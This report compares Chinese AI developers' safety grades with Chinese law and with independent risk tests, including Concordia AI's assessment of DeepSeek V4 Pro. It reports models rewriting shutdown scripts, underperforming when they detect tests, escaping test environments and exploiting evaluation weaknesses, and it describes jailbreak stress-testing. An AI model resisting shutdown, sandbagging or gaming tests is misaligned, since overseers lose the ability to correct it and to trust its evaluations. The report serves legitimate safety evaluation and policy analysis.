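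The sheet defines an F as "No credible framework", and a strict grader might have given one to all three companies. xAI, which does have a framework, got a D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba. Its framework contains numerical thresholds, but a reviewer described them as "effectively non-binding" because nobody has clear authority to act on them. The panel apparently considered a non-binding framework only slightly better than a safety team with no framework.

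Z.ai also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024, but that signature falls under a different domain, Information Sharing. The Seoul text is much more specific than the Chinese one. Signatories promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep a model below them, and not to develop or deploy the model if they can't. They also promise to be open about how they are carrying out these commitments.

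Two years later Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had no official safety framework published "(yet)". This could count against Z.ai more than against DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never made the promise. But because Z.ai signed, outsiders have a definite standard to hold it to, and Z.ai admitted in writing that it had not met that standard. It would be odd to grade a company lower for having promised more than the others, but its signature should eventually stop counting in its favour if it doesn't act on it.

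### Preparing for AI beyond human ability

The leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are weakest in Existential Safety, where their grades are D and D+. The reviewers found that even these companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling AI as capable as people or more so. The reviewers placed the three companies above the rest only because of their published research and their support for outside researchers, so the difference between a D and an F in this domain mostly reflects research output.

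The staff's count of technical safety papers supports this. The count includes work relevant to extreme risks, such as studying a model's internal computations or testing it for deception, and excludes model cards and papers on hallucination.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

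The zeros may be too low. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled most of the list for other companies, and the institute's staff added the Chinese developers. A paper in Chinese, or one whose title doesn't mention safety, would be easy to miss. In their summary, the reviewers also praise Z.ai for "some proactive safety research built into products", which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero unless the research never became a paper. Alibaba received an F with four papers, as did Meta with nine.

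Support for outside researchers also raised the leaders' grades. They run mentoring schemes and give free access to their models, and Google DeepMind funds research directly. The staff found no mentoring or grant programme at any of the Chinese developers. All three do release model weights, which is credited in the sheet as "de facto deep access" for researchers. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which are useful for studying how its behaviour develops.

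The staff found no public strategy document from DeepSeek or Alibaba. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. By the summer, Z.ai said it had a plan internally but hadn't published it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions remained uncertain. That is a fair description of the field, but it applies equally to the companies that have published something.

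Z.ai also gave the fullest answer of the three on monitoring the models its own staff use. This matters because a new model often has access to a company's code and computers for weeks before its public release. Z.ai reported that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal behaviour, and monitors for suspicious outputs in real time. These are serious precautions if accurately reported, but Z.ai ticked them from a list of survey options and did not explain how its system works. It also chose the option that its rules for internal use are less strict than its framework for public release, though it has never published such a framework. OpenAI has publicly described how one of its models reviews the work of its internal coding agents.

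Despite these differences, the panel's published advice to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek was identical, word for word. It advised each company to publish a framework, establish a whistleblower policy and stop relying on government guidance, a reliance it said amounts to "complete passivity" on existential safety. It also told each company that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". "Complete passivity" seems too strong for Z.ai, which reported an internal plan and a monitoring system. "Unverifiable" would be a more accurate description of its precautions.

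### Is a framework only paper?

A sceptic could reply that none of this matters much, because a company under commercial pressure can rewrite its framework. The reviewers' findings about the leaders give this objection a good deal of support.

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The 2026 version promises a delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI now reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Meta replaced "Stop", its instruction for the highest level of risk, with "Develop with Mitigations". Google DeepMind's first framework said the company "would" put development on hold in certain cases, the second said it "may", and the latest contains no such commitment. The panel described these changes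 as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

The grades only partly reflect the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition to B- in the summer. The new policy is more detailed and adds a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, which are reasons for a higher grade. But a company can evidently drop its most important promise and still get a higher grade if it documents everything else more thoroughly, which matters when comparing Anthropic's B- with DeepSeek's F.

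A weakness in the sceptic's argument is that outsiders know the leaders backed down only because the earlier versions are public and can be compared with the new ones. If DeepSeek or Alibaba had an internal rule against releasing a model that could help build a weapon, and dropped it to keep up with a competitor, nobody outside would know. A company can still change a published framework, but the change is visible, and embarrassing enough that companies feel obliged to give reasons.

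This matters more for developers that release their weights publicly, because they cannot undo a release, so the decision beforehand matters most. If DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes a framework, the most useful thing to look for is a specific test result at which it would withhold the weights.

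## Allowing for Chinese law when comparing companies

Before DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba can offer a new chatbot to the public in China, the company has to test it and send the results to a regulator. Outsiders don't see those results, so reviewers who work mainly from public documents can give little credit for them. Whether that is unfair depends largely on what the regulator makes the companies test.

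### What the law requires of a public AI service

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. Providers must not collect personal data they don't need, and must let users see, correct and delete their data. If a model produces unlawful content, the provider has to remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means any general chatbot, also needs a security assessment before launch. Its provider must also make an algorithm filing, an official record of how the system works and what it is for.

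The technical standard for the security assessment is GB/T 45654-2025. The prefix "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory (mandatory Chinese standards begin with "GB" alone). Regulators nevertheless refer to it when they decide whether a company has met its duties under the Interim Measures, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as "a de facto compliance benchmark".

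| Document | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Unlawful content, personal data, filing |
| Labelling measures (2025) and standard GB 45438-2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary, but regulators judge compliance by it | How to do the security assessment |
| Shanghai draft standard on testing large models | None while in draft | Safety tests, including for some dangerous capabilities |
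| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Not binding | AI risks of all kinds, including loss of control |

The institute's briefing for reviewers lists penalties for breaking the binding rules, including fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores, and imprisonment. But the maximum fine comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, so it applies to mishandling personal data, not to weak safety testing.

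Users can also sue. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court holds the provider of a software-based generative AI service liable only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous.

### One chatbot's path through filing

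Suppose Z.ai wants to launch a new chatbot in China. The thresholds below come from TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that later became GB/T 45654-2025.

1. **Training data.** Z.ai samples its sources, rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, and keeps records of where the rest came from.
2. **Answers.** Z.ai, or a testing firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable.
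3. **Refusals.** The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. A model that refuses everything sensitive would therefore fail.
4. **Review.** Z.ai sends its report to the regulator's Beijing office. Officials can question the model themselves before the application goes to the national regulator.
5. **Publication.** If the national regulator accepts the filing, it adds the model's name, the company, the location and the date to a public list. The algorithm filing is a separate procedure that produces a short public description of the system.
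6. **After launch.** Z.ai labels the chatbot's output, handles requests about personal data, and reports unlawful content.

The public can find out that a chatbot passed, but not what the questions were, how well it scored or what officials noticed. If Alibaba's chatbot had passed easily and Z.ai's only narrowly, their entries on the list would look the same.

The Interim Measures exempt models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could run a very capable system for months without filing it. They also have little effect on open-weight models that people download and run abroad.

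### Content rules and catastrophic risks

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Some of these can do serious harm, but they have little in common with the biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of human control that dominate the Index's questions on risk management. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses such frontier risks or defines how to assess them.

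A successful filing under the Chinese rules is not a reliable sign that a model will refuse to help with dangerous biology. The Index's evidence includes the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, which tests whether models refuse hazardous, expert-level questions about viruses. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 100, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview 99.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 98.4, which means that they refused almost nothing, even though all three developers run public services subject to the Chinese rules. The services they offer in China may have extra filters that the test didn't reach. Google DeepMind's model also scored 99.5, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese developers.

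Some Chinese documents do address catastrophic risks. The Shanghai draft lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the capabilities to look for, although its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. If it takes effect as a local standard, it won't automatically apply to Z.ai in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province.

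The broadest treatment of AI risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes under the internet regulator's guidance. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It calls for developers to test their models regularly for potential loss of control, and lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

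TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026, more than three months after the Index stopped collecting evidence. It describes reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. It covers the risks of open release and also faults closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards. An appendix explains how to manage the risks of AI agents.

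China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited version 3.0 of the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes the framework sound more like law than it is. TC260 sets standards but can't fine anyone, and a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule unless a binding one imposes the same requirement. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator maintains its influence through these yearly updates. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a similar preference in legislation, where Beijing has added AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

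Official concern about catastrophic risk seems to be growing, though not steadily. A state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, AI Safety in China reported. In September 2026, the publication reported that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

Officials also admit that current testing has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the regulator's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components was urgently needed. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him alongside Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who described a system combining companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system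 could eventually produce good evidence on dangerous capabilities, but only if the tests cover them.

### A briefing without a formula

The Future of Life Institute gave all its reviewers a two-page introduction to Chinese regulation, plus a summary of the relevant rules at the start of each domain. It wanted them to consider the evidence on Chinese companies in light of the rules those companies face, without assuming that American or European practices are the norm. It gave them no formula for this, so a reviewer could raise a company's grade because the law already requires good practice, lower it because the company does nothing beyond the law, or ignore the briefing.

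The institute's grading scale, however, sets absolute standards that apply regardless of a company's size or location. A reviewer who takes this literally would treat an untested model the same way whether its developer is in Beijing or San Francisco, and could use the briefing to explain a low grade but not to raise it.

The briefing could also be more careful. Its Risk Assessment summary refers to DeepSeek's R1, although the reviewers were grading V4. It also states that no national standard, even a recommended one, explicitly addresses frontier risks, but the Safety Frameworks summary describes a voluntary risk-management standard whose appendix lists weapons development and loss of control.

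The law does earn the Chinese companies credit in one area, watermarking. The grading sheet has a "Yes" for all three, while Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral have "None found" for text. The evidence for the "Yes" is that the law requires labels and the government enforces it, with no check of the companies' products. The "Yes" is also generous, because the Chinese standard requires visible labels and file metadata but makes it optional to hide marks in the content itself. Google DeepMind's system, by contrast, hides a pattern in the choice of words.

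The privacy entries show why a legal duty is poor evidence of compliance. The Interim Measures forbid unnecessary data collection, yet a Chinese government cybersecurity centre found in 2025 that Z.ai's Qingyan app had collected more information than its users had authorised. The finding also counts in favour of the Chinese system, because a government body checked what the app collected.

### Is the comparison unfair?

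The argument for grading Chinese companies more leniently starts with the institute's concession, in its briefing, that they may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. A defender of the companies could add that binding duties are harder to abandon than promises. The four top-ranked companies have weakened their promises, but DeepSeek can't change the Interim Measures in response to competition.

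The contrast between American promises and Chinese law is becoming less sharp. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The institute observed that five companies had published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The leaders' grades therefore partly reflect regulation too, although the panel applied the phrase "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" only to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

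That phrase seems to mean that the three companies earned what credit they have by obeying the law, since the sentence continues "rather than independent safety leadership". If so, their grades should be better where the law is stronger. The phrase could also mean that their grades are low because Chinese law doesn't require a published framework.

| Domain | Strongest relevant Chinese rule in the briefing | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
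|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | Binding: privacy and labelling | C- | C- | D- |
| Information Sharing | Binding: reporting unlawful content | D | D | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | Voluntary standard | D- | D- | F |
| Risk Assessment | Drafts and guidance | F | F | F |
| Existential Safety | Guidance and speeches | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | None | F | D- | F |

Each company's two best grades are in the two domains with binding national rules, which is consistent with the law having raised them. But Information Sharing was also the best domain for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, so Chinese law can't be the main reason for that result. Current Harms is stronger evidence for an effect of the law, because Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta there and came within one step of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, much of the evidence in that domain comes from tests of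 models, and DeepSeek did worse under the same laws. Chinese law may help explain what the three companies have in common, but not why Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47.

The complaint about American and European habits is strongest for a few indicators. Information Sharing includes indicators for reporting to a G7 scheme and signing the EU's code of practice, but the Chinese companies aren't based in a G7 country, according to the sheet. If all ten indicators counted equally and the three companies got nothing for these two, removing them would raise each company's overall score by at most about 0.05, and no letter grade would change.

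The Governance & Accountability domain puts the Chinese companies at a greater disadvantage, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers. Without that domain, Z.ai would average between 0.92 and 1.06, which could raise its grade from a D- to a D. Alibaba would keep its D- and DeepSeek its F. Even with both corrections, DeepSeek would still fail and Z.ai would remain well below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

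Chinese law imposes no binding duties in the areas covered by Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, so the reviewers had none to overlook. Because the institute chose these areas and gave them a third of the total weight, one could reasonably object to using the overall grade as a measure of responsible conduct in general. The objection is weak against the two Fs, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous wherever its developer is based.

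The filings as they stand are no evidence about catastrophic risk. This is only partly because outsiders can't read them. Publishing the 2,000 questions and answers would reveal a lot about political content and discrimination but little about biological weapons. Filing still has some value, because it means that a regulator with the power to keep a product off the market has examined it, while nobody has checked a company's unaudited promise.

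The panel's charge of "complete passivity" is more about attitude, and it fits Z.ai less well than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. Signing a call for governments to act may not count as a plan, but it isn't passive. The sheets contain nothing comparable from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

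Companies could reasonably leave catastrophic risk to the government if it had set binding limits. So far it has only issued guidance, so a company can comply fully with the law without ever testing for the dangers TC260 describes. The Interim Measures don't forbid companies to publish their assessment reports or run further tests of their own, so DeepSeek could do both now.

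## Concordia AI's method: scoring models by testing them

DeepSeek has since paid Concordia AI to test one of its models for severe risks. Concordia AI published the results on 26 November 2026 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. "0813" refers to the version DeepSeek released on 13 August. Concordia AI also scores DeepSeek's models against its rivals' on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, so one of the developers it scores there is a paying client.

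Concordia AI scores a model's answers, not the company's documents, so a developer's score doesn't depend on whether it publishes its policies. This is an advantage when grading companies that publish as little as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. However, it is hard to know what a test score represents.

### Four risk areas and two kinds of test

The platform's first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The 15 included some Chinese developers that the Index leaves out, such as MiniMax and Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models.

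Concordia AI groups risks into four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It tests models in each area with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules. The Capability Score is based on benchmarks that measure what a model can do. The Safety Score is based on benchmarks that measure how well it behaves, usually by counting refusals. The table lists the main benchmarks from the first edition.

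| Benchmark | What it tests | Kind | Result in the first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge about cyberattacks | Capability | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting flaws in software | Capability | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Capability | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
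| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | Planning gene-cloning experiments | Capability | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Best model 71.5, humans 79 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Capability | Slight rise, little variation between models |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests |
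| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | Safety | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | Safety | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety | Four models scored above 80 |

Honesty is an indirect measure of loss-of-control risk. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do, or mislead people about its actions and intentions. But a model could be honest in conversation and still do something nobody asked for when it has access to a computer. Refusals measure misuse risk more directly, since a model that won't explain how to culture a pathogen has at least withheld that explanation.

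### From two scores to a Risk Index

Concordia AI combines the two scores for each area into a Risk Index. Its headline results don't include the formula, but its definition of another term, the Risk Pareto Frontier, makes clear that a higher Capability Score raises risk and a higher Safety Score lowers it. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score.

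The next table shows how much depends on the missing formula. The four models and both formulas are imaginary, and neither formula is Concordia AI's. The first formula multiplies a model's Capability Score by the share of safety points it failed to earn, so a model with a Safety Score of 90 gets a risk score equal to a tenth of its Capability Score. The second averages the Capability Score and the number of safety points the model failed to earn.

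| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | Risk by multiplying | Risk by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 28 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 18 | 42.5 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 12 | 40 |

Model B is riskier than model D under any reasonable formula, because it is both more capable and less safe. The order of models A and C depends on the formula. A is the most capable and the best behaved, and it is the least risky of the four under one formula and the second riskiest under the other. So when a very capable, well-guarded model scores close to a weaker, poorly guarded one on the Risk Index, readers need the separate capability and safety scores to judge which is worse.

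The index can also rise when a developer's safety work has not changed. Suppose the company behind model B releases a successor that behaves the same but has a Capability Score a fifth higher, at 84. The index rises from 28 to 33.6 if calculated by multiplying, or from 55 to 62 if calculated by averaging.

A government worried about total danger should want an index that works this way, since a model that is as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor can do more damage if it is more capable. But the index is a misleading measure of a developer's care, because a company that did no safety work could still score well if its models were too weak to help someone trying to poison people. The Safety Score is the better of the two for judging conduct, and it is the one to compare with a letter grade from the Index.

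### The first edition

The first edition found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen in all four areas over the previous year.

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track a cumulative maximum, the highest value any model had reached by a given date, so they can't fall. If every developer had released a much safer model that autumn, the line would have stayed level. The figures measure the riskiest model on record rather than the typical one.

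Growth in capability alone could explain the 31% rise in the cyber risk index, even if safeguards did not get worse. Over the same year, the top scores on the three hacking benchmarks rose by 28%, 66% and 60%. The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also point to capability. These models had far higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores, and they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier.

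The averages combine very different trends. The GPT and Claude models kept a low Risk Index in every area throughout. Grok's rose sharply in loss of control and Hunyuan's in biology. The Risk Index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax spiked early in the year and then declined in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The decline does not extend to loss of control. A Risk Index can fall only if a model becomes less capable or behaves better, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are unlikely to have released weaker models as the year went on. The decline is therefore fairly good evidence that their Safety Scores improved. Concordia AI did not place Z.ai's GLM models in any of these groups.

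DeepSeek and Qwen still needed to improve at resisting jailbreaks. On StrongReject, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, and a fifth of all the models scored below 60.

The very best models were mostly closed, but across the whole field open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety levels, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The comparison covers models as released, before anyone had tampered with the weights.

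### Two more editions in 2026

The main finding of Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse and putting a filter in front of it, but have no equally simple way to make a model honest or stop it from resisting shutdown.

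Version 2.0 of the platform came out in July, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The 12 August update was headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". By comparison, the largest rise in the first edition was 50% over a year.

New models surely account for some of the jump, but a rise this large in the same summer as a new version needs checking. The older benchmarks left little room for it, since the top scores on two of the three hacking tests had already reached 88.0 and 91.7 out of 100, though the top CyBench score, at 40, could still have more than doubled. Harder tests or a different formula could raise the index without any change in the models. A modest drop in safety could also raise it. If the formula resembled the multiplying one above, model A's risk would triple, from 8 to 24, if its Safety Score fell from 90 to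 70. Comparing the Risk Index of one older model, such as a DeepSeek or Qwen release from 2025, in both versions would show whether the scale changed. If that model's index moved, the scale has changed, and the two versions should not be plotted as a single line.

Crossing the threshold has no consequences for a developer, because Concordia AI has no power over what companies release.

### DeepSeek's commissioned test

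The November assessment examines a single model in more depth than the platform does. Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with the April version and with three competitors: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It left out Qwen. It added a fifth area, harmful manipulation, to the platform's four. It also tested the model with and without additional guardrails, which are safeguards placed around a model, such as a filter that screens requests and answers.

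| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may make laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences easier for people without the training |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but isn't the strongest of the models tested on hazardous compounds or advanced reasoning |
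| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia AI also found it substantially safer than the April version. With guardrails on, it behaved at least as well as comparable open-weight models in the test. These results make it unlikely that DeepSeek does nothing about safety, which is one way to read its F in the Index. However, they concern a later model, and they don't show what DeepSeek did between April and August to produce them.

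The model did much worse without guardrails. In one test, it could rewrite a script that would shut it down, and it did so in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution with both numbers because the model often recognised this kind of test as a test. Without guardrails, the model also broke safety rules in general much more often.

Concordia AI then attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes tactics in response to what the model does. Safety performance dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

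That gain shows that filters can make a large difference in biology, where the Index's evidence includes V4 Pro's failure to refuse hazardous questions about viruses. The gain doesn't show that every service running V4 Pro has filters.

Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. These terms address the most obvious pressures on a paid assessor, but an assessor may still hope to be hired again. The report includes findings on jailbreaks and shutdown that a client wouldn't choose to advertise, which counts in its favour. Concordia AI also says that the European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations invited to a workshop on what should qualify an outside evaluator. The invitation is a sign of experience, but it doesn't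 show that Concordia AI meets those requirements.

The report came out 15 weeks after the model, by which time the weights had been publicly available for months.

### Thresholds, papers and company practice

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to help developers decide, among other things, what level of risk would be too high. It covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to *Publications*, a page run by the lab's safety group, AI45Lab. This structure is close to the one SaferAI drew up for the Index's grading sheets. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have therefore had a Chinese template for a safety framework since the summer of 2025.

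The lab applied the framework to existing models in a companion series of test reports. They cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, scheming, AI research outside human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The lab proposes "yellow lines" and "red lines" for these areas to give early warning.

In its list of the seven areas, AI45Lab says the scheming tests cover dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The newest report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), adds cyberattack scenarios and tests of AI agents, and proposes ways to reduce the risks it measures. Its guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", named after the line on a graph along which safety and capability rise at the same rate. The safety and capability of the reasoning models in Concordia AI's first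 edition had risen at very different rates.

The lab's yellow and red lines are not binding, and the companies' record on voluntary commitments is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it had signed. Chinese developers renewed and slightly expanded their domestic safety commitments at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from that second round.

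Concordia AI tracks company practices in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website. The reports also cover subjects other than companies. For example, the spring 2024 edition covered technical research, domestic and international governance, expert views and public opinion as well as "lab and industry practices".

Concordia AI also counts Chinese research papers on frontier AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia found 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, an increase of more than half in ten months. The increase shouldn't be credited to the companies, because the research groups are concentrated at universities. This fits with how few safety papers the Index counted from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

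### Where the scores can mislead

Many of the platform's benchmarks are public, so other people can repeat the tests, but the questions can also end up in a model's training data, intentionally or not. A model that has memorised the answers to a capability benchmark looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the specific questions in a safety benchmark looks safer than it is. Some evaluators keep their questions secret for this reason, as the American company Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

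In the DeepSeek assessment, Concordia AI checked for contamination of this kind and audited the test logs. It found some attempts to skip the work by searching directly for answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Few of these attempts succeeded outright, but when one does, the model gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown.

The auditors also looked for refusals in the capability tests. Such refusals can distort a Risk Index. A model that declines to attempt a hacking exercise scores zero on it, which lowers its Capability Score even though a user with a good jailbreak can still get at the knowledge. The same refusal might then count twice in the developer's favour, as lower capability and as better safety.

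Refusal rates are an unreliable measure of safety even when a model interprets the prompt correctly. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio are both supposed to measure whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, but their results differed widely in the first edition. In SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, and 35% refused fewer than half. In SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A model's Safety Score in this area must therefore depend heavily on how Concordia AI weights the two tests. The drop of 40 to 65 points under jailbreaks is another reason not to rely on refusal rates alone, because people who want help with a weapon are unlikely to give up after one refusal.

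A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses harmless requests. Without a check for needless refusals, like the one in the Chinese filing rules, a developer could raise its Safety Score by making its model refuse all questions about viruses, including those from biology students.

Scores are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because each score covers one combination of a model and its safeguards, which users can change. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro without guardrails, as it would run for anyone who downloads it and adds none. But the testing was black-box, so the results don't cover someone who retrains the weights to stop the model refusing. In that case the Safety Score is close to irrelevant, and the Capability Score is the better guide to what the model could help that person do.

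For a company that plans to run the model on its own servers for honest purposes, the figures without guardrails are the right starting point. Unless the company builds its own filters, it will be running the model that rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. The 12% figure applies to the model with guardrails.

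## Checking the grades against other independent tests

Several groups besides Concordia AI have tested Chinese models, so a reader who doubts a company's grade can compare it with how the company's models behaved in those tests. Much of the apparent disagreement between assessors comes from differences in the exact model version, what counted as a good result, and whether the developer's own filters were running, so it helps to check these first.

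The Index's Current Harms domain already includes test results. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in that domain, and DeepSeek got a D-.

### Behind the Current Harms grades

The averages in this domain combine tests that measure very different things. The table lists the tests separately, using figures that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. Higher is better in the first seven rows, and lower is better in the last six, which come from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard.

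| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | Alibaba Qwen 3.6 Max preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (HELM Safety) | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (HELM Safety) | Refusing plainly harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BBQ (HELM Safety) | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (HELM Safety) | Withstanding hostile questioning | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
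| XSTest (HELM Safety) | Being harmless without being unhelpful | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench, average | Refusing improper requests | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM, average | Truthfulness, fairness, privacy and more | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks on AI agents | 90.9 | 75.8 | No result |
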